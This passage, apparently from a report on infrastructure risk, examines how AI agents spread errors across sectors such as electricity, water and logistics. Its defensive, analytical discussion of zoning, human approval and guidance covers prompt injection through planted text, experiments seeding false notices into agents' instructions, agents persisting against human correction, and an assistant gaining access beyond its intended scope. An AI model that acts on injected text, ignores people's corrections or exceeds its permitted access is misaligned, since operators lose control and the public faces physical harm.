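
Permissions alone would not be enough, since the software needs permission to discharge batteries. They help more when an agent has no need to act in one of the two sectors. For example, an agent that can read electricity data but operate only water pumps may still act on a false reading, but it cannot send a bad command to the grid. ASD's ACSC recommends giving the jobs of reading, coordinating and acting to separate agents, and checking permissions at every action instead of once at start-up. Dividing networks into zones can further limit an agent's reach.

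### Agents that accept each other's messages as fact

An agent can also pass an error to another agent when neither has access to the other's systems. A water company's agent might ask an electricity utility's agent whether a substation will have power on Tuesday, then schedule its pumps around the answer. If the answer is wrong, the water company's own agent turns the false claim into commands to the pumps.

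*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent hands work to another. The receiving agent may pass on an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Adding an agent to check another's work can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far one false claim spreads through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions, then counted the agents that relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and some of these teams included a reviewer or quality checker.

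How fast the error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In a chain, it moved from one agent to the next. In teams with a supervisor, it reached all the workers soon after the supervisor adopted it. Where agents broadcast their messages to one another, it spread in no more than three message steps.

Where the error started mattered even more. In the two frameworks with a supervisor, an error planted in the supervisor spread to 100% of the team, while one planted in a worker spread to 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A coordinating agent that served several infrastructure operators would be in the supervisor's position.

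Xie and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the results. In each round, every connected agent that has adopted the error has a probability β of passing it on, and an agent that has adopted it has a probability δ of dropping it. An agent connected to m others that have adopted the error will therefore adopt it in that round with probability

1 − (1 − β)^m

For teams that broadcast their messages, the best fit gave an agent, in each round, a 37% chance of adopting the false claim from any one agent that sends it (β = 0.37) and a 2.5% chance of dropping it once adopted (δ = 0.025). An agent that hears the claim from three others therefore has a 75% chance of adopting it in a single round.

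The model predicts that an error few agents have adopted will spread if β times the number of agents each one listens to is greater than δ. With three connections, that product is 1.11. Since δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the error would spread at first even if agents always dropped it after one round. To prevent this, agents would have to be less likely to adopt the error, for example by checking claims when they receive them.

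### When an error changes the answer

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how errors in agents' input affected the final answers. They ran three Qwen language models in six arrangements of agents, which answered questions by combining facts from several documents. They put the errors either into input shared by all the agents or into the input of a single agent.

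| Where the error entered | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input shared by all agents | 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Input of one agent | About 2 to 4 percentage points |

The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. How the agents were arranged also made a large difference. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a densely connected mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement that limited the number of feedback rounds.

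The two experiments measured different outcomes, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on a claim, and found that whole teams came to rely on one planted notice. An error given to one agent did little damage in the second experiment, where Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. The planted notice also had unusual authority, since agents are designed to follow their standing instructions. In the second experiment, the other agents still had the correct input and could outweigh the one that did not.

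An error is therefore most dangerous when several agents take it from the same source and have nothing to check it against. Operators in different sectors could easily be in that position if they all used the same weather forecast or electricity price. This is good evidence for part of premise 4, that errors can pass through groups of agents. It is weaker evidence about infrastructure, where a meter reading or an engineer may contradict the agents, and it doesn't show how often errors would cross between sectors.

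Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these responses along the paths between agents, much as the branching model of two sectors multiplies a and b. The method ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but predicted the size of each effect less reliably. In a separate test in which they disabled one agent, the method found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most.

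Operators could use a similar method to find the riskiest handover before they connect their agents. But a water company would need to run tests on the electricity utility's agent, and the utility might not allow that.

### A wrong entry in a shared store

Agents can also pass on errors through shared files, databases and other records. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which summarises a study by the Gradient Institute, describes a public experiment in which several agents used the same file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file with a name that implied it should contain 93 contacts. The other agents treated the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted, and all of them switched to trying to recover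 it. People repeatedly told them the list had never existed, but the agents carried on.

A stored error can go unnoticed for a long time before it does any harm. Suppose an electricity utility and a water company share a register of which substation supplies each pumping station, and an agent enters the wrong substation for one station. Eight months later, the utility schedules maintenance that requires switching off the substation that actually supplies that station. The utility's agent finds no pumping station listed under that substation, so it sends no warning. The water company's agent checks the same register and leaves the station's tank half full instead of filling it before the outage. When the power goes off, the pumps stop, even though both agents checked the register.

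Such an error moves slowly until an agent acts on it. That leaves plenty of time to catch it, but nobody has a particular reason to look. A source and an expiry date on every entry would help, as would a rule that only the water company can change entries about its own pumps. The department suggests saving checkpoints so that agents can return to the last state known to be good. After eight months, though, returning to a checkpoint would also erase the correct entries made since, so the register would need a history that lets staff undo a single change.

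### Many agents reacting to the same signal

Agents that never communicate can still act together if they respond to the same price or alert. The fullest study of this in infrastructure is a December 2025 paper by Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems. Their main case is a smart grid, an electricity network that uses computing and communications to match supply with demand. It has agents at every level, from home appliances and batteries to national grid control and cross-border trading.

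Darius and colleagues constructed this scenario by assuming that the agents exist and reasoning about what they might do. They acknowledge that human operators currently run the grid's control centres.

Darius and colleagues describe a herding scenario in which a favourable forecast for renewable energy leads trading agents to buy electricity, which raises the price. Other agents follow the rising price and buy too. The trade press reports the increase, more buyers arrive, and the price eventually collapses. Darius and colleagues compare this to the 2010 stock market "flash crash". They add that some agents would trade against the trend and calm the market, but that even brief imitation could do damage.

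The first step is doubtful, because plentiful wind or sunshine usually makes electricity cheaper, so a trader who expects such weather has a reason to sell. Electricity is also harder to hoard than shares, which limits how long a bubble can last. But the same general mechanism could start with a false warning of scarcity, which would give many agents a better reason to buy at once.

The scenario also includes agents that learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. Darius and colleagues cite warnings about this from the OECD and Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. Customers would pay more, but the high prices would not by themselves spread a failure to another sector.

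The last pattern Darius and colleagues describe comes closer to premise 4. Agents trained together may develop signals that people cannot read. These signals make coordination efficient in familiar conditions, but coordination may break down in unfamiliar ones, and engineers would then struggle to find out why. Darius and colleagues expect the damage to reach finance, telecommunications and logistics, though power cuts would cause much of it. One of their examples is the network scientists' account of Italy's 2003 blackout, which UCTE's investigation did not support.

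Herding matters most for infrastructure when agents control equipment, such as pumps, freezers and chargers, as well as trades. Suppose a false price alert causes agents at 400 waterworks, cold stores and data centres to cut each site's electricity use by 0.5 megawatts. If they all respond within a second, the grid suddenly has 200 megawatts more than it needs. If each agent waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand falls by only about a third of a megawatt per second, and power stations can adjust.

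A random delay would prevent the sudden shock, but the agents would have to compare the alert with a second source to prevent the mistaken reduction. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends that organisations with interacting agents share monitoring data and use automatic circuit breakers to detect and stop collusion. Sharing monitoring data could also reveal herding, which no single operator would see in its own logs.

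### The cyber agencies' guidance

In the allied guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, ASD's ACSC warns that unexpected behaviour in one component can spread through later steps and affect an entire system of agents. It attributes this to the close connections between agents, their tools and outside services, and to people's limited understanding of how groups of agents interact.

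According to the guidance, such a failure could also be hard to investigate. When several agents each complete a small part of a task, their logs may be fragmented and their reasoning unclear, so staff may be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused a mistake. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the warning about "cascading failures across interconnected systems".

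To limit the spread of errors, ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that operators isolate high-risk agents from the rest. It suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Several agents may all approve the same mistake if their models make correlated errors, so the person's approval is more valuable than theirs, provided that the person has information that didn't come from the agents.

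The guidance illustrates these risks mostly with invented scenarios inside one organisation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also considers agents that belong to different organisations, where "no single organisation's controls reach all of them". It suggests a shared agreement with common standards and infrastructure, which it compares to the rules that let an airliner fly from Sydney to Singapore under two air traffic control systems. An electricity utility and a water company would need something similar, but they answer to different regulators.

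### A wrong forecast in three sectors

An invented example shows how an error could pass through electricity, logistics and insurance without interrupting service in any of them. On Monday at 14:00, a grid operator's agent forecasts demand for Tuesday evening. A data fault causes one region to be counted twice, so the forecast is 12,000 megawatts instead of the correct 10,000. Only 11,000 megawatts of supply will be available, so the agent warns large customers of possible power cuts from 16:00 to 20:00.

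One of those customers stores and transports frozen food. Its agent hires 30 lorries to move the stock to another warehouse, starting at 06:00 on Tuesday. Some of the food thaws during loading. The agent records the reason for the move as "power cut" and files a claim with the company's insurer, whose agent pays it on Wednesday.

| Handover | What the receiving agent gets | Check that would catch the error |
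|---|---|---|
| Demand data to grid agent | A total that includes one region twice | Compare the forecast with demand on recent evenings with similar weather |
| Grid agent to cold-storage agent | A warning of possible cuts | Ask the grid operator's staff to confirm the warning, and compare the length of the cut with the time the warehouse can stay cold |
| Cold-storage agent to insurance agent | A claim for food lost in a "power cut" | Look at the warehouse's electricity meter for Tuesday evening |

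Each agent treated the cut as more certain than the one before it had. The grid agent described it as possible, the cold-storage agent planned for it as if it were definite, and the insurance agent paid as if it had happened. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends structured handoffs, in which agents fill in defined fields instead of writing free text. These could prevent this kind of error. One field might state whether an event is forecast or confirmed, and another when the forecast expires. But agents could still pass on a wrong figure, such as the 12,000 megawatts, in a structured message.

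A check must also use information that the original error has not affected. If the cold-storage agent asked the grid agent to confirm the warning, the grid agent would probably repeat it, because it would still be using the faulty data. The warehouse's own records would be more useful. If they show that a full warehouse stays cold for 12 hours without power, a four-hour cut is no reason to move anything, whether or not the forecast is right.

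In the chain-shaped teams that Xie and colleagues tested, each agent had an estimated 92% chance of adopting an error from the agent before it. At that rate, the error would pass through both handovers between companies about 85% of the time. If each receiving company had an independent check that caught nine errors in ten, the error would pass through both about 1% of the time. These figures only illustrate the value of checking, since the 92% comes from agents in one team, and a logistics company might be much more suspicious of an outside warning.

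The agents exchange their messages within minutes, but the lorries do not start loading until 16 hours later. If the grid operator's staff find the fault at 17:00 on Monday, the cold-storage company can still cancel the lorries, perhaps for a fee. The staff have to withdraw the warning as well as correct the forecast, because the cold-storage agent has already acted on the warning and may never check the forecast again. By Tuesday morning, a correction can still stop the insurance payment, but the food will already have thawed.

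## Zones and conduits in industrial control standards, and AI agent access

An AI agent can send a bad command only to equipment it can reach. Operators have spent decades limiting which computers can reach which equipment, mainly to keep intruders out. They sort equipment into zones and guard the channels between zones, called conduits. Premise 5, that the remaining barriers will not stop an error in time, depends partly on how well these zones limit what agents can reach.

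### Layers from the plant to the office

The Purdue model is the older way of dividing a control system. Researchers at Purdue University developed it around 1990 to plan the use of computers in factories, and security engineers adopted it later. The table shows the model's levels, with examples of AI use from the joint principles on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partners published in December 2025.

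| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Readings for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | SCADA systems and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the historian | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
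| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for business tasks, and analysis of plant data |

*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that the main aim is to stop an intruder in the office network from moving into the control system. Many operators have added a buffer network, called the industrial demilitarised zone (DMZ), between levels 3 and 4 of the original model, which did not include one. Office and control computers connect to the buffer but never directly to each other.

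A level in the Purdue model shows how close equipment is to the physical process, but not how much harm it could do. The controllers for a car park's lights and a waterworks' chlorine are both on level 1. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* describes the model as increasingly a baseline, and the risk-based zones of a newer standard, IEC 62443, as more flexible.

### How an operator draws its zones

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC, develops it together with a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA). In part 3-2 of the series, ISA (2020) defines a conduit as a "logical grouping of communication channels" that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements. An operator applies the method in seven steps:

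1. List the assets in the system, and identify its perimeter and every point of access.
2. Make a first estimate of the risk from cyber incidents.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits. Business equipment goes in different zones from control equipment. Safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through outside networks are also kept apart.
4. Compare the estimated risk with the risk the operator is willing to tolerate.
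5. Where the risk is too high, study each zone and conduit in detail, set a target security level for it, and add protections until the remaining risk is tolerable.
6. Document the requirements, with drawings of the zones and conduits and the assumptions behind them.
7. Get the approval of the asset owner, usually the operator itself.

*Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes a simple example of zones and conduits in a research testbed that simulates a factory with three moulding machines and several robot arms. The testbed has four zones: the office, a buffer, the shop floor and a separate zone for old equipment. Each zone connects to the rest through a single conduit with a firewall.

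The target security level runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how strong an attacker the zone should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 covers sophisticated attackers who know control systems, and level 4 covers such attackers when they also have extensive resources.

A zone can have a different security level for each of seven requirements: identifying users, limiting what they can do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. IEC gives the example of a zone with levels (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), in that order. This zone needs strong checks on users but less protection for the confidentiality of its data. Operators can keep using old equipment that cannot meet a requirement if they compensate in another way, such as by putting a firewall in front of it.

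A target level does not specify which messages a firewall should allow. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) derives firewall rules from three of the seven requirements. The conduit must identify the sender, the sender must have permission for the command, and the message must belong to a flow that the zone plan allows. Under restricted data flow, for instance, a historian might be allowed only to send readings to the buffer. The paper also cites earlier researchers who found little guidance on implementing conduits.

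The levels classify attackers, so they fit AI agents poorly. An agent that makes a mistake resembles the careless employee of level 1, but it may have valid credentials in several zones and be able to send hundreds of commands a minute.

### One-way links

Many conduits need to carry data only from the plant to the office. A firewall can enforce this with a rule, but someone can change the rule by mistake. A data diode enforces it in hardware, typically with a light transmitter on the plant side, a receiver on the office side and no fibre for a return signal.

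*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, describes a common arrangement in which the operator copies the historian through a one-way link to a second historian in the buffer zone, and office systems query only the copy. Vendors and other outsiders who need access to the plant connect to an intermediary in the buffer zone, which relays the session.

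NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction in which data flows. A false reading from a faulty sensor passes through the diode like any other. The sender also gets no acknowledgement, so the copy can fall out of date without the plant's equipment detecting it. Software that reads the copy therefore has to check the time of each reading.

### Perimeter rules for the North American grid

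IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of NERC, the grid reliability body, are mandatory for companies that own or run the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada.

Under these rules, a utility rates its control systems as high, medium or low impact. It must put an electronic security perimeter around networked high- and medium-impact systems. All outside traffic must pass through identified access points, and the utility must record a reason for each kind of traffic it permits and block the rest. People who log in from outside must go through an intermediate system, with encryption and more than one proof of identity. Low-impact systems have lighter rules.

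NERC defines interactive remote access as access that a person initiates, and has treated exchanges between systems separately. Some of the rules for remote log-ins might therefore not cover an agent that logs in by itself, although its traffic would still have to pass through a permitted access point. Whether those rules applied would depend largely on how auditors classified access by an agent acting on an engineer's behalf.

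### Each operator protects its own system

Neither CIP nor IEC 62443 was written to isolate one sector's systems from another's. CIP covers the high-voltage grid but leaves out most local distribution, and it does not apply to waterworks or telephone companies. According to ISASecure, which certifies products against IEC 62443, the standard's developers first wrote it for the process industries, and companies have since applied it to building automation, medical devices and transport. But each operator applies the standard to its own system.

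ISA explains that each control system presents a different risk to the organisation and that organisations differ in how much risk they tolerate. When an electricity utility rates the consequences of an attack, it can include the harm that a power cut would do to a waterworks. However, the waterworks has no vote on the rating, which the utility's own management approves.

Suppose a battery company's agent has accounts at both an electricity utility and a telephone company. The utility and the telephone company each have a drawing that correctly shows a conduit to an outside user, but neither drawing shows that both conduits lead to the same agent. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* notes that modern grids include new kinds of company besides the traditional generators and network operators, which makes such gaps more likely.

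### What a conduit can check

A conduit can check a message's sender, protocol and destination, as well as some of its content. NCSC recommends checking messages at important boundaries against a schema, which describes the structure and values the receiver should expect, and decoding any nested content before checking it.

A schema could reject an order to fill a tank to 900% or drain it below 40%. But it would accept an order to lower the tank to 45%, and whether that order is sensible depends on facts outside the message. For example, it might be a serious mistake the day before a planned power cut. A human engineer can also send a bad order, but usually knows about the power cut or can ask.

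An AI agent with access to two zones also acts as an undocumented conduit between them. When an agent takes readings from a historian in one zone and writes to a maintenance system in another, the firewall records two permitted flows. Neither record shows that the agent used the readings to decide what to write. An agent that can read from and write to four zones creates 12 possible routes from one zone to another, even if the operator approved only the agent's four connections.

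Some of these routes carry text. A language model receives instructions and data in the same form, so a sentence in a document can change what it does next. In a prompt injection attack, which the December 2025 principles list among the risks of AI in OT, someone plants such a sentence deliberately. A sentence can also have this effect by accident, for example when an agent reads an old maintenance note containing "always bypass this alarm" and treats it as a current instruction. The office firewall would let the note through because it is an ordinary document.

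### A water utility with three zones

A hypothetical water utility has an office zone, a supervisory zone and a safety zone. The office zone holds email and the work-order system, which tells technicians what to repair. The supervisory zone holds the SCADA server, the historian and the operators' screens. In the safety zone, a separate controller closes a valve if a detector senses leaking chlorine gas. The safety zone sends its status to the operators' screens but accepts no commands from the network. Technicians can change its equipment only on site.

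The utility then installs an AI assistant in the office. The assistant can read live plant data and contractors' emails, and can create work orders. The utility considers this cautious because the assistant has no permission to operate anything.

The assistant notices that the chlorine detector has read exactly zero for two weeks. The reading is correct, because there has been no leak. But most other sensors fluctuate constantly, so the assistant concludes that the detector has failed and creates an order to disconnect and replace it. A technician disconnects it on Monday and the replacement arrives on Thursday, so for three days nothing would close the valve if chlorine leaked.

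The error entered the safety zone on a work order that a technician carried in, while the zone's network boundary stayed intact. An attacker could get the same result by hiding an instruction in a contractor's emailed report.

The utility can keep the assistant but redesign its access. It copies the historian to the buffer zone through a data diode, and the assistant reads only the copy. The assistant can draft work orders, but a planner must approve each one before technicians see it. If an order involves safety equipment, a safety engineer must also approve it after testing the equipment on site. In this case, the engineer would have exposed the detector to a little test gas and found that it worked.

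| Path | Before the assistant | With the assistant | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant data to the office | Daily report | Daily report and live queries by the assistant | One-way copy in the buffer zone |
| Office to supervisory zone | Engineers' guarded log-in | Engineers' log-in and the assistant's account | Engineers' log-in, enabled only for booked work |
| Plant data to work orders | Planner reads the report and writes the order | Assistant writes the order | Assistant drafts, planner approves |
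| Outside email to work orders | Planner reads the email and writes the order | Assistant writes the order | Assistant drafts, planner approves |
| Work orders to safety equipment | Technician follows a planner's order | Technician follows the assistant's order | Safety engineer tests the equipment and approves first |

The one-way link removes the assistant's account on the historian, which an intruder could have used to get into the supervisory zone. Only the approvals address the mistake about the detector. The link would not have prevented it, because the copied readings would also have been zero.

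The approvals help more when they are independent of each other. Suppose the assistant drafts two harmful orders a week, one in ten of them involves safety equipment, and the planner catches 90% of all harmful orders. About ten harmful orders a year still reach technicians, including one that involves safety equipment. If a safety engineer independently catches 90% of what the planner misses, a harmful order for safety equipment gets through about once in ten years. If the engineer only looks at the same flat line of zeros the planner saw, the second approval may add very little.

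### The December 2025 principles

CISA and its partners recommend much of this redesign. They prefer designs in which the operator pushes data out of the OT network, so that an AI system has no lasting connection into it. They suggest one-way transfers and staging areas that staff can audit. They also want AI to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines, which would let investigators see which commands came from the AI.

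The principles treat human oversight differently for AI that advises and AI that acts. Operators can put an advisory system's recommendations through the usual review for proposed changes. The agencies urge caution with systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before staff notice them, and advise limiting such control unless a person is involved. They advise keeping language models out of safety decisions because the models are unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods. In the same entry, they list a higher risk of "cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions".

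The utility's assistant would have complied with a narrow reading of this advice, since it neither controlled equipment nor formally made a safety decision. But its work order had the same effect as a safety decision. An operator therefore has to trace an AI system's output through any steps that people carry out, to the point where it changes something physical.

The agencies also tell operators to compare false alarms with real faults. Suppose ten of a utility's 1,000 pumps will fail next month. A model flags nine of them, but also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 warnings are right. A planner who sees this many false alarms may start to dismiss the warnings, or may approve them all to save time, and either habit makes human approval a weaker safeguard.

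Pushing data out works best for AI that only advises. AI built into OT devices may need an internet connection, and a model that adjusts equipment has to send commands back. For these, the agencies recommend asking vendors whether the product can run on site, keeping the ability to switch AI features off, and falling back to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. The principles are voluntary, and the agencies note that most international AI standards were developed with office IT in mind.

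### Zero trust in April 2026

A conventional perimeter gives a lot of freedom to anyone who gets inside. Under zero trust, by contrast, each request for access needs its own justification, and defenders assume that an intruder is already in the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with the US departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, explains how far operators can apply zero trust to control systems.

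The guide rejects applying office security methods unchanged to industrial systems. Many old devices cannot verify a user, and a scan that is routine in an office can knock one offline. Operators also need emergency access that a failed log-in check cannot block. The guide therefore bases its approach on zones. It calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in operational technology and says that isolating critical functions prevents failures from cascading between connected systems.

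CISA also recommends finer divisions within a zone, some of which would suit agents. An operator can set separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. An agent could then read a pump's speed but not change it, or change the speed but not the limit that protects the motor. Temporary access would also help, since an agent that uses the historian for ten minutes a day doesn't need a permanent account.

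The guide covers attackers, not AI, but it describes a problem that also applies to agents. Intruders who use a system's own tools are hard to detect because their commands look like normal work, as a mistaken agent's commands would. The guide suggests defining the range of valid behaviour for the process and raising an alarm when behaviour falls outside it, a check that does not depend on who sent the command.

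### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

In late April 2021, criminals got into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They logged in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer. By 6:10 a.m. the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of its pipeline.

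The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that the company stopped the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to its control systems. Investigators found no evidence that the attack had reached those systems. Some press reports said the attack had disrupted billing, so the company could not be sure of charging customers correctly.

The pipeline restarted on 12 May, but supplies took several more days to recover. Many filling stations in the south-east ran out of fuel, partly because of panic buying, and American Airlines added refuelling stops to two long-distance routes from Charlotte. As far as anyone knows, the attack did not cross from the office network to the plant network. The service stopped anyway because staff could not be certain of that at the time, and the loss of fuel then affected other sectors through their ordinary dependence on it.

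Later guidance addresses both problems. NCSC tells operators to ask whether a business system failure could force a plant to shut down. CISA advises them to design each zone to keep working without outside networks, and to decide in advance when to disconnect systems and who may give the order.

An AI assistant can bring back the same uncertainty. If the water utility learned that someone had been tampering with its assistant for a month, it would have to determine which of that month's work orders were sound. Until it knew, it might have to stop maintenance or shut down equipment that was working properly. A log of who or what wrote each order would shorten the search.

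### Whether good zoning can hold an agent

A supporter of these standards can reply that an agent is one more asset. The operator can list it in step 1, put it in its own zone in step 3, and give each of its conduits a target level and a short list of permitted commands. An agent that a vendor runs in the cloud arguably belongs in the existing category of devices that connect through outside networks. If the agent goes wrong, it can do only what its conduits allow, and fixed limits in the local controllers, such as a minimum tank level, would still apply.

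This reply is largely right about reach. In the water utility, the damage came through a path missing from the drawing, and an engineer who had traced the assistant's outputs could have found it. The method also gives an operator a reason to refuse access that an agent does not need. It helps less when the agent needs the access to do its job, since a permitted command can still be wrong. CISA also lists privilege escalation among the risks of agentic AI. This happens when an agent gains more access than its owner intended, and a drawing made at installation would not show the added access.

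The reply also depends on operators applying zoning well, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The security company Dragos reported weak perimeters in 77% of its client assessments in 2021 and 50% in 2022. Its clients are not a random sample, and the figures do not cover agents, but they suggest that zoning was improving and still often poor. CISA reported in 2026 that most OT networks work without authentication or encryption, and that operators often leave newer protocols' security features switched off. On such a network, a conduit cannot reliably establish who sent a command.

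Network diagrams can also be incomplete. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link that appears on no diagram. In 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant through a contractor's line that bypassed the company's firewall. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) reports that site-wide systems such as historians and scheduling software are also common targets, because they connect the control system to the office. These are the systems an AI assistant is most likely to use.

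Zoning can be a strong barrier against an agent within a single operator's systems, as long as someone traces the agent's paths and keeps the diagram of zones and conduits up to date. The barrier is weaker between operators in different sectors, because no one is responsible for a diagram that covers all their systems.

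## City operations centres and digital twins

Some cities and countries have a single view of several operators' systems. A city operations centre is a room or building where staff from different public services, and often from utility companies, watch the same screens and coordinate their work. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system that its owners update with data from that system. An AI agent added to either could see several sectors at once because their data has already been combined.

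The harm an error can do depends on whether the system shows data, recommends action or sends commands. When heavy rain approaches a city, a system that only shows data puts rainfall, river levels and traffic on one map. A system that recommends action might propose closing an underpass and emptying a storm tank. One that sends commands would lower the barrier and start the pumps itself. Sending commands to equipment in more than one sector is control coupling in the full sense. At the other two levels, each operator still decides what to do, but a wrong map or a bad recommendation can mislead several operators at once.

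### Rio de Janeiro's operations centre

Rio opened its operations centre at the end of 2010, after landslides in April of that year killed dozens of people in the city. Rules in the official gazette of the city government, Prefeitura do Rio, require the agencies for civil defence, slope safety, drainage, street lighting, transport and traffic to staff posts there around the clock. Hodja, Martins and Dallabona, in *Da cidade inteligente à inteligência nas operações urbanas*, describe private utility companies working in the same space.

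The centre also sets the city's alert level, and a landslide model from the city's partnership with NASA is one trigger for changing it, according to Expresso Carioca. That puts the centre at the second level. A false landslide warning could send several agencies' crews to the wrong hillsides, though each agency would still give its own orders.

Rio's water company, Águas do Rio, monitors and controls 1,034 pumping stations, reservoirs, treatment works and similar plants from its own control centre rather than the city's operations centre, according to its software supplier, Elipse Software (2023). Correio da Manhã (2026) reports that in August the company added AI software there that tracks the voltage and current of pump motors and flags signs of wear or overheating. Staff decide how to respond.

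The city's shared building has also gained AI, but for other purposes. A consortium that includes the operations centre is developing AI to forecast extreme rain, according to LNCC's *Rionowcast Project Holds Workshop on Extreme Rainfall Prediction in Rio de Janeiro* (2025). In January 2026 the city's AI surveillance centre, which helps the police with investigations, moved into almost a whole floor of the building. It has 110 analysts and other specialists, up from 38 (Prefeitura do Rio, 2026). So in Rio the AI that monitors the pumps has stayed within one operator, which counts a little against premise 3, that AI will connect control across sectors.

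### Hangzhou's City Brain

City Brain is the most ambitious of these systems. One of its founders recalls in a UN-Habitat report (2026) that it began in 2016 with nearly twenty institutions and companies. It was first used for traffic, and early trials included adjusting traffic lights, so part of it has sent commands, though only within one sector. By 2025 it combined 25 "scenarios", or areas of use, and tracked 475 indicators of the city's condition, according to Zhu (2025).

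On 31 March 2025 the city announced version 3.0, which uses the language model DeepSeek-R1. Zhu describes the aim as an "urban intelligent entity" that perceives its surroundings, makes its own decisions and acts on them. If such a system had permission to operate equipment in two sectors, it would fit the argument's prediction of a cross-sector agent. Zhu's examples are much more modest: a sleep and mental health adviser that handles about 17,000 consultations a day, and an assistant that answers questions about civil affairs. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) adds a virtual police officer that helps residents with paperwork.

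The system in the city's announcement that comes closest to infrastructure monitors geological surveys to prevent accidents on construction sites. It had covered 1,743 projects and issued 2,434 risk alerts. Nobody has published how many of those alerts were correct or how builders responded, so the figures don't show whether the system made sites safer.

Other Chinese cities have made similar additions. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Aids Urban Governance Efficiency* (2025) reports that Changping, a district of Beijing, connected DeepSeek to its city operations system, and gives the example of a transport alert near an amusement park. These accounts all come from governments or official media, which have a reason to make the systems sound advanced, yet none describes a language model operating pumps, power lines or signals.

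### Singapore's national twin

The Singapore Land Authority scanned the island with lasers on aircraft and vehicles to build what the OECD's *Virtual Singapore* calls the world's first digital twin of a country. Flat maps could not show buildings and infrastructure that overlap above and below ground. Construction Briefing's *First digital twin of a country* reports that the authority shares the full three-dimensional map with several government agencies, which use it to manage their assets. Different sectors therefore use the same underlying map.

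Singapore's electricity grid has its own digital twin, which the Energy Market Authority and its partners began in 2021. It has two parts, one that models the equipment and one that models the network.

The term "digital twin" is used loosely. MLex's *Singapore launches digital twin playbook for enterprise adoption* (2026), which summarises official guidance for companies, defines one as a "live, data-driven virtual replica". A map made from laser surveys meets that definition only if someone adds live data to it.

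### CReDo: three sectors in one flood model

The UK's Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) combines data from the electricity distributor UK Power Networks, Anglian Water and the telephone company BT for part of East Anglia. Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo Benefits report* lists some of the links between these companies' networks. Substations power pumping stations and telephone exchanges, water can cool the exchanges, and some substations need a telephone line because they have no mobile signal.

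CReDo's software starts with a map of the flood depth at each site. A site fails if the water is deeper than its defences can withstand. The software then follows the links from each failed site to the sites that depend on it, takes account of some of their backup equipment, and adds up the cost to the operators, their customers and others. It can do this for one company or for all three together.

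Frontier Economics' *CReDo Phase 2* (2023) reports a test with the companies' real data. In a simulated one-in-500-year coastal flood, 79 sites failed because of the water and another 230 failed because something they depended on had failed. The total cost was about £27 million. If each company spent its share of £1.1 million on the sites that mattered most to itself, they would prevent £15.0 million of that cost. Spending the same sum on the sites that mattered most to all three together would prevent £17.2 million, about 15% more.

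The gain comes from protecting sites in a different order. UK Power Networks, counting only its own costs, would protect a large substation before a smaller one. The smaller one ranks higher for the three sectors together because it powers important Anglian Water and BT sites. Nine of the top ten sites in the joint ranking were substations, and Frontier Economics notes that the money Anglian Water would spend on its own pumping station could do more good at some of them. A water company may find it hard to justify to its customers using their bills to protect another company's substation.

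The result is an illustration, as Frontier Economics stresses, and several simplifications affect it:

- The 230 indirect failures include those within one company, such as a small substation that loses its supply from a larger one, so they are not a count of crossings between sectors.
- Every outage lasted 48 hours, and nobody brought in mobile generators or rerouted supplies.
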